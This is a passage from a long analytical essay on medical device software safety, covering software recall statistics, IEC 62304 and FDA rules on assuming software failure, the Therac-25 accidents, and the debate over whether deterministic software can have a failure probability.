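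The recall figures provide little evidence about whether design controls worked, because they cover recalls only up to 1998. According to the FDA, the quality system regulation's design controls applied to device software developed after June 1, 1997, so most of the recalls must have involved software that makers developed before the rule took effect. The figures do help to explain why the FDA wanted such controls.

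Later figures are hard to compare with these:

| Period | Share of US device recalls due to software | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1983–1991 | 165 of 2,792 (6%) | Wallace and Kuhn |
| 1992–1998 | 242 of 3,140 (7.7%) | FDA |
| 2011 | 24% | FDAnews, from FDA data |
| January–March 2025 | 31 of 236 (13%) | 24x7, from Sedgwick data |
| January–March 2026 | 24 of 219 (11%) | 24x7, from Sedgwick data |

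The first row comes from *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (Wallace and Kuhn, 1999), which covers the same recalls as their other paper. The 2011 share comes from FDAnews, a trade publication. The two most recent counts come from Sedgwick, a company that tracks recalls, as reported in 24x7, a magazine for people who maintain hospital equipment. Software was the second most common cause in early 2025, after device failures. 24x7 reported that software tied with mislabelling for second place among named causes a year later, leaving aside any sterility problems. These organisations may define a "software" recall differently, so the jump to 24 percent and the later fall could partly reflect how they counted.

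Even consistent counts would not give a failure rate. The share of recalls attributed to software depends on how many devices contain software, a number that has grown enormously since 1983, and on how often other causes lead to recalls. Each recall counts once, whether the fault affects ten pumps or ten thousand, and the counts are not divided by the number of infusions. More recalls might even mean that makers have become better at monitoring complaints and admitting to faults, both of which are part of the process.

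A better test would compare similar products developed with and without the process. That is difficult in the United States, where the law has required design controls for nearly all new device software since 1997. Comparing products from before and after the rule would be easier, but software grew more complex over the same years, so a change in failures would not prove whether the process worked. Recalls do show that faulty software still reaches hospitals decades after the rule took effect, so complying with it does not prevent every fault.

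### Checking the process instead of the product

Lepmets, McBride and McCaffery (2016) argue in *Towards Safer Medical Device Software Systems* that an audit checks how a maker developed its software, which doesn't necessarily show how good the software is. They see the large share of recalls due to software as a sign that faulty systems pass their audits. They suggest this may happen because following a prescribed process doesn't improve the product, auditors know too little about software development, or standards lag behind current practice.

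An auditor can confirm that the pump's maker wrote an alarm requirement, reviewed it, tested it and signed every record, even if the requirement does not cover low flow rates. To notice that gap, the auditor would need to understand tubing and infusion rates as well as software.

Part of the reply is that the process includes tests of the product, such as the one in which somebody clamped the line and timed the alarm. The IEC also says that its standard does not cover validation of the finished device, so compliance was never meant to establish whether the pump is safe. Its technical report *Medical device software* (2014) describes following an agreed set of practices as "one way" to get well-designed software. The FDA doesn't rely on compliance alone either. According to a summary of its submission requirements by PQE Group, a consultancy, a maker can declare that it conforms to IEC 62304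 instead of describing its maintenance and configuration practices, but it still has to supply system test results.

The life cycle process includes testing the software itself, but those tests reveal a limited amount about how reliable it is. In an infusion pump, for example, engineers choose which classes of input and which boundary values to test, and their choices are only as good as their understanding of the pump. If every test passes, the manufacturer has good reason to think that the faults it looked for are absent. But it cannot tell from the test records whether the alarm fails to sound in one blockage in a thousand or one in a million.

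Lepmets and colleagues would keep the process and add a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the maker has identified and controlled the risks of a particular system. They say the FDA has required one for infusion pumps since 2010. A safety case for the alarm would start from the claim that nurses will learn of a blockage in time, and the maker would have to show why the evidence supports it. That makes the gap at low flow rates harder to overlook. But they acknowledge that developers tend to interpret evidence in favour of what they already believe, and that published studies have found faulty reasoning in real safety cases. A safety case also cannot provide a failure rate if the evidence does not contain one.

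### European law and the next edition of the standard

Section 17 of Annex I to the EU Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) requires makers to design devices that contain or consist of software to perform repeatably, reliably and as intended. It also requires them to develop the software according to the state of the art, taking into account the principles of the development life cycle, risk management, verification and validation. A European pump maker therefore cannot treat a good process as a legal substitute for reliability. But section 17 sets no failure rate and prescribes no statistical test, so in practice the maker can use its life cycle records as the main evidence that it has met both requirements.

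The regulation doesn't name IEC 62304. The EU can list a standard in its Official Journal as "harmonised", which lets makers presume that following it satisfies the matching parts of the law. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, says the current edition is not harmonised under the new regulation but considers it the state of the art. European standards bodies plan to prepare the annexes needed for harmonisation alongside the second edition.

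An earlier attempt at that edition passed its vote in the IEC but failed in ISO and in CENELEC, the European electrical standards body. The committee then circulated another draft, the IEC's *Health software* (2021), but the project ended around the turn of 2022. The committee started again, and its 2025 draft drew just under 1,500 comments. On July 2, 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group planned to issue a second committee draft. The institute expected the final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029, while the official IEC forecast was October 2028. Critical Software, an engineering company, gives a much earlier timetable, with the final draft stage starting in May 2026 and publication in 2027. The institute's account is more specific about the committee's work and more consistent with a draft that still had so many comments to resolve.

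The new edition would keep the present structure and cover health software in general, including hospital information systems. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that two levels of rigour would replace the three safety classes. Under the scope published in *Medical device software* by BSI, the British standards body, assessors would still judge conformity by inspecting documents. The draft names infusion pumps among its examples and covers software that uses machine learning, but it leaves out data quality and the validation of an AI system's emergent functions. It refers makers to other standards and technical sources for both.

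## The rule that software failure is assumed to happen

To estimate the risk of a wrong dose, a pump maker needs the probability that the dose calculator will fail. For about two decades, the FDA and the IEC have often told makers to set this probability to 1, treating the failure as certain. Both have since softened the rule, and they have not always given the same reasons for the rule.

### How the wording changed

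The best-known version of this rule is in the FDA's 2005 guidance on premarket submissions. The FDA wrote that "software failures are systemic in nature" (evidently meaning systematic) and that traditional statistical methods therefore cannot determine how probable they are. It recommended that makers assume the failure will occur and base their estimate of risk on the severity of the hazard. That a failure is systematic does not settle whether it can have a probability, and the FDA gave no argument on that question.

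IEC 62304 followed a year later with a similar rule. According to the Johner Institute, the 2006 edition said that engineers had not agreed on how to find the probability of a software failure by traditional statistical methods. It then required manufacturers to assume a probability of 100 percent for any malfunction that could lead to a hazard. Saying that engineers have not agreed on a method is a weaker claim than the FDA's, because they may still find one.

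In 2009 the IEC published TR 80002-1, a technical report on applying ISO 14971 to software. It advises makers not to concentrate on probability, because the probability of dangerous software anomalies is very difficult to estimate and software does not fail randomly through wear and tear. It recommends that they instead look for anomalies that could endanger someone, and most often judge the risk by severity alone. A note in the report makes the stronger claim that nobody can accurately estimate the probability of software failures, because they are systematic. But a program that does not wear out may still have a failure rate.

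The IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) narrowed the rule in IEC 62304. The Johner Institute points out that makers must still assume a failure probability of 1, but only when deciding the software's safety class. They may use a more realistic figure when estimating the risk itself.

The latest version of the rule is a footnote in the FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023), which replaced the 2005 guidance. The agency now says only that the probability of a software failure is "often difficult to adequately estimate". It warns that unrealistically low estimates could lead makers to choose the wrong risk controls. It says makers may sometimes do better to look for dangerous failures than to estimate their probability, and should then set the probability to 1. The wording is so close to the IEC's 2009 report that the FDA probably adapted it. The footnote does not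 mention systemic failures, wear or the limits of statistical methods.

| Document | On the probability of a software failure | What the maker should do |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, 2005 | Traditional statistical methods cannot determine it | Judge risk by severity, assuming the failure occurs |
| IEC 62304, 2006 | Engineers have no agreed statistical method | Assume 100 percent |
| IEC TR 80002-1, 2009 | Very difficult to estimate | Judge risk by severity alone in most cases |
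| IEC 62304 as amended, 2015 | No known method guarantees complete safety | Assume 1 when choosing the safety class |
| FDA, 2023 | Often difficult to estimate | Set it to 1 in some instances |

### The arithmetic for a pump

Suppose a fault in the dose calculator can set the pumping rate ten times too high. The pump also has a hardware limiter, a separate circuit that stops the motor when it runs too fast. The maker estimates that the limiter would miss one such error in 1,000, and that one overdose in ten would injure the patient. If the maker sets the probability of a software failure to 1, then

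chance of harm = 1 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

or one in 10,000.

The probability of 1 therefore applies to the software failure, not to the injury. *An overview of the IEC 62304 standard and software safety classifications*, from the training company Medical Device HQ, calls it a common misunderstanding that software makes the probability of harm 100 percent. Risk managers usually split the probability of harm into P1, the chance that a dangerous situation arises, and P2, the chance that the situation then causes harm. In the pump example, P1 is 1 × 0.001 and P2 is 0.1.

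The maker can support the last two factors with evidence. By the success-run formula, 2,995 trials of the limiter without a miss would show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than one error in 1,000. Hospital records of past overdoses could support the 0.1. The figure for the software has no evidence behind it and needs none, because the rule assumes that the software will fail.

Assuming failure can change the estimated risk a great deal. If the calculator really failed in one use out of 1,000, the chance of harm would be one in 10 million, which is "improbable" in the example bands from ISO 14971. Under the rule, the estimate is one in 10,000, which is "probable". To lower it to one in 100,000, the maker has to build a limiter that misses only one error in 10,000, or add another safeguard. Removing faults from the calculator would not lower the estimate, because the rule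 assumes the calculator fails.

The FDA does not say whether the failure probability of 1 is per infusion, per pump lifetime, or per some other unit. If the calculator fails on every infusion, a hospital that gives 10,000 infusions a year should expect one injury a year. If it fails once in the life of each pump, the expected rate is one injury for every 10,000 pumps. The maker has to choose a unit before it can compare the result with any limit.

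The maker also has to decide which failure to assume. Suppose the limiter trips at 500 ml an hour. It will protect an adult who should get 100 ml an hour and is about to get 1,000. But if a newborn who should get 2 ml an hour is about to get 20, the limiter will not trip even if it works perfectly. Its chance of missing that error is 1, so the chance of harm rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The 0.001 chance of a miss was correct only for errors large enough to trip the limiter. To know how often the limiter would help, the maker would need to know how often the software makes large and small errors, which is the kind of estimate the rule was supposed to make unnecessary. The cautious course is to assume the worst error that the limiter cannot catch.

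A maker who judges risk by severity alone, as the 2005 and 2009 documents suggest, doesn't do this arithmetic. An overdose can kill, so the maker rates the risk as severe with or without the limiter. This method is simpler and avoids false precision about the other factors, but it gives the maker no way to show that a good limiter has made the pump safer.

### Safety classes and controls outside the software

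In IEC 62304 the assumption helps to decide how much work the maker must do. The standard has three software safety classes, and the IEC defines them by what could happen in the worst case:

| Class | If the software fails, after allowing for controls outside it | Examples of what the class adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | It cannot lead to a hazardous situation, or the risk is acceptable | The basic activities |
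| B | There is an unacceptable risk of an injury that is not serious | A procedure for avoiding common software defects |
| C | There is an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury | A detailed design for each unit, and any separation between parts that safety depends on |

The decision tree in the amended standard, which LDRA reproduces, starts every program in class C. The maker first asks whether a failure of the software could lead to a hazardous situation. If it could, the maker asks whether the risk remaining after controls outside the software is unacceptable. The severity of the injury decides between classes B and C only if that risk is unacceptable.

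Without the limiter, the pump's dose calculator belongs in class C, since a large overdose could kill. Suppose the limiter reliably holds the flow to a level that could cause nausea at most. The software then drops to class B if the maker finds that risk unacceptable, or to class A if the maker finds it acceptable. Under ISO 14971, the maker sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies with the same pump could reach different classes.

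The IEC lists hardware, an independent software system, health care procedures and other means as possible controls. One of the Johner Institute's examples is a second software system, on its own hardware, that checks the first and steps in when something is wrong. Another is a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. A maker who relies on a user usually has to run usability tests to show that people notice the errors. A monitor inside the same software system may be a good safeguard, but it does not lower the class, because a processor failure that stops the calculator may stop the monitor too.

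Before 2015 this was more restricted. LDRA describes the earlier practice as using external hardware to lower software from class C to B, or from B to A. The amendment allows other kinds of control, and under its definitions software that starts in class C can end in class A if the controls are good enough.

Accepting a second software system as a control is hard to reconcile with the rule. If every program has a failure probability of 1, the checking program also fails and can't protect anyone. The IEC must therefore be relying on the two systems not to fail together, and a maker can only judge how likely that is by assuming something about how often each one fails.

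Even class A software needs some process. Team-NB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to the Implementation of EN 62304:2006* (2013), written by a group from industry and the bodies that certify devices in Europe, describes the class A activities as the minimum needed to show that the software belongs in class A. The maker may have to reclassify the software later if the risk analysis changes, for example if someone discovers that the limiter does not protect newborns.

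The FDA has its own scale, and risk controls do not lower a device's level on it. In 2005 the scale had three "levels of concern", and a device whose software could cause death or serious injury was at the highest level regardless of its safeguards. The 2023 guidance has two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. Makers should submit Enhanced documentation if a software failure could present a probable risk of death or serious injury, again before counting any controls. The FDA says "probable" is meant to exclude purely hypothetical risks. A pump with an excellent limiter could have class A software under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation for the FDA.

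### The Therac-25

The usual argument for assuming that software will fail is based on the history of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed this history in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

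The Therac-25 treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing a much stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, it struck the patient directly. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL left much of that protection to software on the Therac-25.

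A clinic in Tyler, Texas, had treated more than 500 patients on its machine when an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If the operator finished the correction within that time, part of the program missed it, and the machine fired with conflicting settings. This happened to two patients in the spring of 1986, and both died. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the problem at first. The clinic's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising until they could enter the data fast enough.

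AECL's 1983 safety analysis, a fault tree, left out software errors on the grounds that the company had tested the programs extensively and that software does not wear out. AECL did assign a probability of 10^-11 to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10^-9 to its selecting the wrong mode, but gave no justification for either figure. People often cite these as AECL's estimates for its software, but Leveson and Turner infer from the stated assumptions that they covered only hardware failures in the computer. If the second figure was a probability per treatment, it meant the computer would select the wrong mode once in 250 million treatments.

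With probabilities that small, a hardware interlock looks like a waste of money. If AECL had entered a probability of 1 instead, the analysis would have shown that nothing else would prevent a software error from harming the patient. Investigators later found the same editing fault in the software of the Therac-20, where it blew fuses but injured no one because the hardware kept the beam from coming on.

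The accidents are strong evidence for hardware safeguards and for including software in a risk analysis, but weaker evidence for assuming a failure probability of 1. An engineer who had guessed that the software would select the wrong mode once in 100,000 treatments would also have wanted an interlock, because the error could kill a patient. The rule would have added protection against the engineer's own optimism. AECL showed such optimism after an accident in Ontario in 1985, when it blamed a switch, changed the design, and announced that the machine was safer by at least five orders of magnitude, although the software faults remained.

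Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304* acknowledges that it is uncertain whether following this modern standard would have prevented all of the machine's problems.

### When no hardware stands behind the software

The pump's one-in-10,000 result depends on its limiter. If the maker instead sells the dose calculator as an app for a nurse's phone, the nurse is the only safeguard. Suppose a nurse would overlook one wrong dose in five, and one overdose in ten would injure the patient. Because the rule sets the probability of software failure at 1, the chance of harm is 1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or one in 50. Few makers could call that acceptable, even if the app rarely failed.

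This is the Johner Institute's main objection to the 2006 rule. Its example is a program that displays the wrong medication. If the program is always wrong, the chance of harm is between 1 percent and just under 100 percent, depending on how often people notice the mistake and how well patients tolerate the wrong drug. The institute concludes that a maker of stand-alone software cannot work with such a figure and has to estimate the real one. It also says that outside controls do not work for such software. That seems too strong, since the institute itself accepts a user's check as an outside control, though such checks are seldom as dependable as a circuit that cuts the power.

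Georg Heidenreich, who followed the discussions in the joint ISO and IEC working group, replied that the committee meant the 100 percent figure only for safety classification, not for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. The 2015 amendment supports him by stating this limit in its text. The misreading was easy to make, though, and according to the institute, some auditors still insist on the old sentence.

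The reply does not apply to the FDA's 2005 guidance, in which the agency told makers to assume failure when they estimated risk. Heidenreich ruled out that use. Makers who sold in both markets therefore had a narrow rule from the IEC, at least as its committee understood it, and a broad one from the FDA until 2023, when the FDA limited its advice to some cases.

The Johner Institute suggests that makers should be able to assume a failure probability of no more than one in 100 per use, instead of 1, if they develop software professionally and their tests cover nearly all of the relevant code. For software with a good record in the field, it suggests a figure at least ten times lower. In the phone app, one in 100 would reduce the chance of harm from one in 50 to one in 5,000. The institute doesn't derive the figure from data on medical software, however, and high coverage alone cannot establish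 it. It argues more persuasively that a rough estimate may be enough, because each band in a typical risk table spans about two orders of magnitude and a maker needs to know only which band the software falls into.

The institute also asks why software should be singled out. User mistakes are hard to predict too, and nobody tells makers to assume that every user will make every mistake. One possible answer is that makers can watch a sample of nurses use the pump and count their errors, but whether they can do something similar with software is disputed.

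### An estimate or a decision rule

A failure probability of 1 is wrong if taken as an estimate. The Johner Institute observes that a single correct test result refutes it. If the pump's calculator failed on every use, the maker would find out in the first test.

The rule makes more sense as a way to decide when a device is safe enough. If p is the true probability that the software fails dangerously, m is the chance that the limiter misses the error, and h is the chance that the overdose then injures the patient, the chance of harm is p × m × h. Since p cannot be more than 1, this cannot be more than m × h. A maker who finds m × h acceptable therefore doesn't need to know p, provided that m and h are right for the worst error the software could make.

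The FDA's 2023 footnote fits this reading. The FDA's stated concern is that estimates will be too low, and a manufacturer who sets the probability of software failure at 1 cannot underestimate it. A decision rule can be useful without being true, just as an engineer may design a bridge to hold a lorry in every lane at once without expecting that load.

When m × h is too high, as it is for the phone app, the maker knows only that the app would be unsafe if it always failed. The result is the same for an app that fails once in ten uses and one that fails once in a million, so the maker cannot use the rule to decide which of them to sell.

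Assuming that software fails can also make a helpful device look harmful. Suppose nurses who calculate doses by hand make a dangerous mistake once in 100 calculations, and the app would make one in 10,000. Switching to the app would prevent 99 of every 100 mistakes. A maker who assumes that the app always fails would conclude that it makes mistakes 100 times more common. The FDA allows a maker to justify a risk that it cannot reduce further by showing that the benefits outweigh it. But an app that gives the wrong dose every time has no benefits, so this comparison requires a realistic value of p.

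The FDA does not list the cases in which makers should set the probability of software failure to 1. From the arithmetic, it seems they can do so whenever controls outside the software are enough to make the device safe. Where those controls are not enough, as with the phone app, the maker needs a figure below 1 and some evidence for it. The FDA's footnote does not explain how to get either.

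## Whether deterministic failure rules out a failure probability

To give the phone app a failure probability below 1, its maker would have to find out how often the app fails. The FDA's 2005 guidance ruled out traditional statistical methods for this because software failures are systematic, but gave no argument. *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, sets out the usual reasoning in order to answer it. A program that fails in certain circumstances will always fail when they recur, which seems to leave no uncertainty for a probability to measure. In steps, the argument is:

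1. Software does not wear out.
2. Given the same input and the same internal state, a program gives the same output.
3. Repeating a test therefore adds nothing to the first result.
4. So a software failure has no probability, and testing a sample cannot measure one.

Versions of this argument are common among engineers. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), written to advise the US nuclear regulator, describes a dispute within software engineering. Some engineers denied that software fails at all, because it does not physically change when it gives a wrong result. Others said that software either works or does not, so its reliability is zero or one. Daniels and Tudor still hold the zero-or-one view in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022). They write that software has no corrosion, fatigue or fungus,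 and that an engineer who asks for its reliability should be told it is either "1" or "0".

Whether software "fails" without physically changing is mostly a question of terminology, since the pump underdoses the newborn either way. The absence of wear doesn't support the argument against a failure probability either, because it makes the statistics simpler. The argument therefore depends on its steps about repetition and probability.

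### One input repeated, or many inputs drawn at random

The dose calculator that drops decimals shows where the argument goes wrong. Suppose that in one hospital, 0.2 percent of calculations are for babies small enough for the missing decimals to cause a failure, and that the program is otherwise correct. A tester who enters the same patient 59 times will see no failures if the patient is a 70 kg adult, and 59 failures if the patient is a 2.6 kg newborn. As with the 59 identical copies, the first result determines the other 58, so the argument is right that repeating the same test adds no evidence.

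But nurses enter data for different patients throughout the day. Although the program always responds the same way to the same data, nobody can predict whether the next calculation will be for an adult or a small newborn, and therefore whether it will fail.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, express this as a formula. For each possible input d, let Corr(d) be 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 if it is not. Let Distr(d) be the share of uses in which d occurs, so that Distr as a whole is the operational profile. The probability of failure on demand, p, is the chance that the program fails on one use drawn from that profile:

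p = sum over all inputs d of Distr(d) × (1 − Corr(d)).

Inputs that the software handles correctly add nothing to the sum, so p is the share of uses that trigger a fault. For the dose calculator, p is 0.002.

The formula assumes that the program is deterministic. Corr(d) is always 0 or 1 and depends only on the input, which according to Ladkin and Littlewood is what it means for software failures to be systematic. All the randomness comes from Distr(d). The claim that reliability is either one or zero is true of any single input, but p is an average of these ones and zeros over inputs, so it can take any value in between.

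The tester can run 59 calculations by picking one input at random from the profile and repeating it, or by drawing a new input from the profile each time. With new draws, the chance of seeing no failures is 0.998^59. The table compares the two methods and adds a children's ward where the dangerous inputs are 20 times as common, so p is 4 percent.

| Chance that 59 calculations show no failure | Whole hospital (p = 0.2%) | Children's ward (p = 4%) |
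|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen input, repeated 59 times | 0.998 | 0.96 |
| 59 inputs, each drawn at random | 0.89 | 0.09 |

Both methods produce the same number of failures on average, about 0.12 per test in the hospital and 2.4 on the ward. Repeating one input puts all the failures in the rare test that starts with a bad input, so the tester learns no more than from a single calculation. Random draws spread the failures across more tests, and on the ward a tester would see at least one failure in 91 percent of tests.

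The National Research Council cites George Finelli's term "error crystals" for regions of the input space in which a program produces errors. A failure occurs when an input falls in one. In the dose calculator, the error crystal lies among the lowest weights. Its boundaries stay fixed until someone changes the program, but how often a nurse enters a weight inside it depends on the patients.

### The same program on two wards

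The same unchanged calculator had a failure probability of 0.2 percent in the hospital and 4 percent in the children's ward. On average, that is one wrong dose in 500 calculations in the hospital and one in 25 in the ward. A failure probability therefore depends on both the program and how it is used, so a maker's figure is incomplete unless it comes with a description of the use.

Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, has argued for decades that software can have a failure probability even though it fails deterministically. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000), he uses "systematic" to describe how a fault turns into a failure. The word does not describe the series of failures a hospital sees over time, because that depends on when the triggering inputs arrive. Littlewood concludes that the same reliability measures suit both systematic and random failures,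 though the statistical models for estimating those measures generally differ.

Littlewood also warns that engineers cannot test a program in one setting and then use reliability models to predict how it will do in another. In the example of the two wards, one multiplication was enough to get from 0.2 to 4 percent only because we knew which inputs trigger the fault and how much more common they are on the ward. A tester would normally know neither, and anyone who did know which inputs trigger the fault would fix it. A tester who has seen only 59 correct calculations from the whole hospital therefore cannot convert that result into a failure probability for the ward.

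A maker therefore needs a realistic operational profile before it can draw test inputs. A research report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cautions that a program's inputs may depend on one another. In the dose calculator, the dose a nurse enters depends on the patient's weight. If a computer drew weights and doses separately, it would often pair newborns with adult doses, which nurses hardly ever enter, and would rarely produce the combinations nurses do enter.

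The profile should also match the purpose of the claim. In the NRC report, a reactor's protection software has a separate profile for each kind of accident, because the software receives different signals in each. A pump maker could similarly state one failure probability for adult wards and another for neonatal care. The overall figure of 0.2 percent is correct for the whole hospital, but the neonatal figure is more relevant to a newborn's parents.

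### What the mathematics requires

The success-run formula assumes independent trials with a constant chance of failure, which statisticians call a Bernoulli process. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, engineers often want to plug their numbers into such a formula without checking that it applies. Before using it, they should confirm those two assumptions and also be able to show that:

- the program starts each trial in a known state, and its output depends only on that trial's input;
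- somebody detects and records every failure, with no false reports;
- future inputs will have the same distribution as the ones observed;
- nothing unnoticed in the surroundings affects the result.

Here the engineer should prove determinism in order to use statistics, whereas the argument above treats determinism as a reason not to use them. The requirement is meant to ensure that earlier trials cannot influence later ones.

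Taken literally, it would exclude most software, because most programs store information from earlier inputs. The pump's occlusion alarm, for example, has to count high pressure readings. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore treat a whole series of readings as a single input. Their own example is a program that has to store earlier temperatures to detect a rapid rise. As long as the program returns to the same starting state after each series, the result depends on that series alone. For the alarm whose programmer forgot to reset the count, "high, normal, high, high" becomes one input, on which the alarm always sounds too early.

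Treating a series of inputs as a single input works well when the series is short. But an operating system may run for months between restarts, and everything it receives in that time would count as one very long input that will almost certainly never recur. Ladkin and Littlewood write that they do not see how anyone could show, in a practical case, that future inputs of this kind will have the same distribution as past ones. A manufacturer therefore has a much better chance of estimating the reliability of a dose calculation than of the operating system it runs on.

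The engineer must also decide what a trial is. An occlusion alarm can fail by staying silent during a blockage or by sounding when there is none. Silence is a failure on demand, so each blockage is a trial. A false alarm can happen at any moment, so the natural measure is failures per hour of running. Engineers model these failures with a Poisson process, the continuous-time counterpart of the Bernoulli process.

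Missed failures make a program look more reliable than it is. If the staff who check the calculator's results notice only half of the wrong doses, a true failure probability of 0.2 percent will look like 0.1 percent. One failure can also hide another. If the hardware limiter stops the motor for some other reason just as the calculator produces a wrong rate, the hospital may record a stopped motor and never learn that the rate was wrong. Ladkin and Littlewood want failures hidden this way counted too.

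They say the distribution of inputs must be identical, not merely similar. Some software has a maintenance mode that opens when someone enters a particular combination of inputs, and in that mode it no longer does its normal job. If that combination never came up in the old use but occasionally does in the new one, a record with no failures will be misleading. But if the new combination makes up one use in 1,000 and the other inputs keep their old proportions, p can rise by at most 0.001. A maker that needs only a rough estimate could accept that, unless the program stayed in maintenance mode afterwards, because a single such input would then make every later use fail.

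Independence can fail on the ward even when it holds in the test. A computer can draw each test patient independently, but a real 2.6 kg newborn may need ten calculations in a week, and all ten will be wrong. The long-run share of wrong doses is still 0.2 percent, so the estimate of p is sound, but the failures come in clusters. After one wrong dose, the chance that the next is wrong is much higher than one in 500.

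### Dates, satellites and other inputs that testers forget

Daniels and Tudor accept that a program's output is either right or wrong, but they say it is usually unwarranted to assume that the chance of success is the same every time. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, and its owners would have been very confident in it, but it would have failed the next day.

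Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the date is one of this program's inputs. No date in the record will occur again in future use, so the two sets of inputs do not overlap. Statistics offer no grounds for confidence about untried inputs. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the example a textbook mistake, because a proper test would sample from all the dates on which people will use the program. A pump maker could do this by setting the pump's clock to dates chosen at random from its working life. About one test in 1,461 would then fall on a leap day.

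This answers the example, but only because everyone now knows that the date matters. Daniels and Tudor also say that it is very hard to identify everything in its environment that a program depends on, and Ladkin and Littlewood give a supporting example. The developer of some moderately critical software assured assessors that it did not use GPS and that they had deliberately tried to avoid depending on it. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. Ladkin describes a similar case in which a ship's radar failed when experimenters jammed GPS. The manufacturer had said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on GPS timing signals.

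An operational profile written without observing the devices in use would have omitted the satellite signal in both cases. Trials in real hospitals would include such hidden inputs, but only under the conditions that occurred during the trial, so they could miss a rare event such as a jammed signal. Dependence on hidden inputs is therefore a serious practical objection to any particular estimate of the failure probability, but it does not prove that the probability does not exist. It also undermines tests that engineers design by hand, since they cannot choose a boundary value for an input they do not know about.

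Littlewood and Strigini accuse Daniels and Tudor of mixing up three complaints: that people misuse the methods, that the model does not fit, and that there is too little evidence. They agree that the Bernoulli model does not always fit, and say that more general models exist for cases in which the failure probability p changes. But they consider the Bernoulli model reasonable for systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency, because the demands on such a system may come a year apart and one is unlikely to affect the next. Daniels and Tudor allow that the model may suit a simple software interlock with no memory. The two sides are therefore closer on particular systems than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about how much software resembles the interlock.

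### Whether the number only measures ignorance

Another objection is that people can assign software a failure probability, but that probability is not a fact about the software. Singpurwalla (1995) argues in *The failure rate of software* that talking about a program's failure rate generally makes no mathematical sense, and that where it does, the rate is "personal" and exists only in the engineer's mind. On this view, someone who says the dose calculator has a 0.2 percent chance of failing is describing only their own uncertainty.

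A panel of nuclear risk experts that Brookhaven National Laboratory convened for the NRC agreed that software failure is "basically a deterministic process", but also that software failure rates and probabilities are meaningful and can be used in reliability models. In the panel's view, people use probabilities because they do not know all the variables that determine a failure.

The panel's reasoning also applies to hardware. A pump's speaker burns out because of its materials, its temperature and the current through it. An engineer who knew all of these exactly might predict the day it fails. Nobody does, so makers test a sample of speakers and state a probability, and regulators accept it. Ladkin describes probability in general as an interpretation that people place on a situation, and quotes the statistician David Spiegelhalter's view that it may not exist, except perhaps at the subatomic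 level. If that rules out assigning a failure probability to software, it also rules out assigning probabilities to speaker failures and coin tosses.

Someone who knows everything relevant about the program can still be uncertain whether it will fail on its next use, because that depends on the patient. A programmer who has found the whole-kilogram fault and can list every weight that triggers it cannot say whether the next patient will be a small newborn. The hospital's records can show how often such patients occur. If 20 of the last 10,000 calculations were for babies in the dangerous range, the frequency is 0.2 percent. Anyone can check that figure, and it would be evidence against an engineer's personal probability of one in a million.

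Singpurwalla's description fits better when nobody has seen a failure. The maker then doesn't know whether the program contains a dangerous fault, and the answer doesn't vary with the mix of patients, because the program either has one or doesn't. A statement such as "there is a 90 percent chance that this program has no dangerous faults" therefore expresses a degree of belief. It is easy to confuse this with the chance of failing on the next use, because both are probabilities about the same program. The National Research Council makes a similar distinction in risk assessment between the probability of an event and the uncertainty about that probability. p still has a meaning even when the maker is very unsure whether it is 0 or 0.002.

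For nuclear plants, the National Research Council committee preferred an uncertain failure probability to none. It observed that analysts who were reluctant to give software a probability often left it out of their calculations, which is the same as assuming that it never fails. The committee concluded that assigning a failure probability to software is not substantially different from assigning one to many other rare events, as long as good quality assurance comes first. Nancy Leveson, a committee member who had helped to reconstruct the Therac-25 accidents, did not agree with that conclusion. AECL's unjustified figures for computer errors show why someone might distrust such numbers, but random testing can provide the evidence that AECL lacked.

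### When the same input gives different results

Whether the same input and state give the same output depends on what counts as "state". If the state includes every value in memory, the exact timing of every signal and whatever else the processor is doing, the claim is close to true by definition. But then a tester can almost never repeat a test exactly, so the advice that repetition is useless applies to hardly any real test. If repeating a test means only that the nurse enters the same numbers again, ordinary software can give different results.

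One reason is that programs accumulate state. Daniels and Tudor describe a program with a 16-bit counter that works 65,535 times, then gives a wrong output the next time because the counter returns to zero. If the pump uses such a counter for keystrokes and a typical calculation takes 20, the counter overflows around the 3,277th calculation after the pump is switched on, whichever patient's data the nurse enters.

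Ladkin answers with an example of a similar counter and says that the tester should reset the program before each trial, as developers normally do to control its behavior. Resetting makes the trials independent, but the result then applies only to pumps that have just been reset. If nurses leave their pumps on for months, 10,000 tests that each begin with a restart will all miss the overflow. The maker has to either reset the pump in use as well or treat the counter's value as another input and draw it at random from the values that pumps reach on wards. A nurse who picks up a pump that has been on for a long and unknown time has about a 1 in 3,277 chance of encountering the failure, so the failure has a probability even though it is deterministic.

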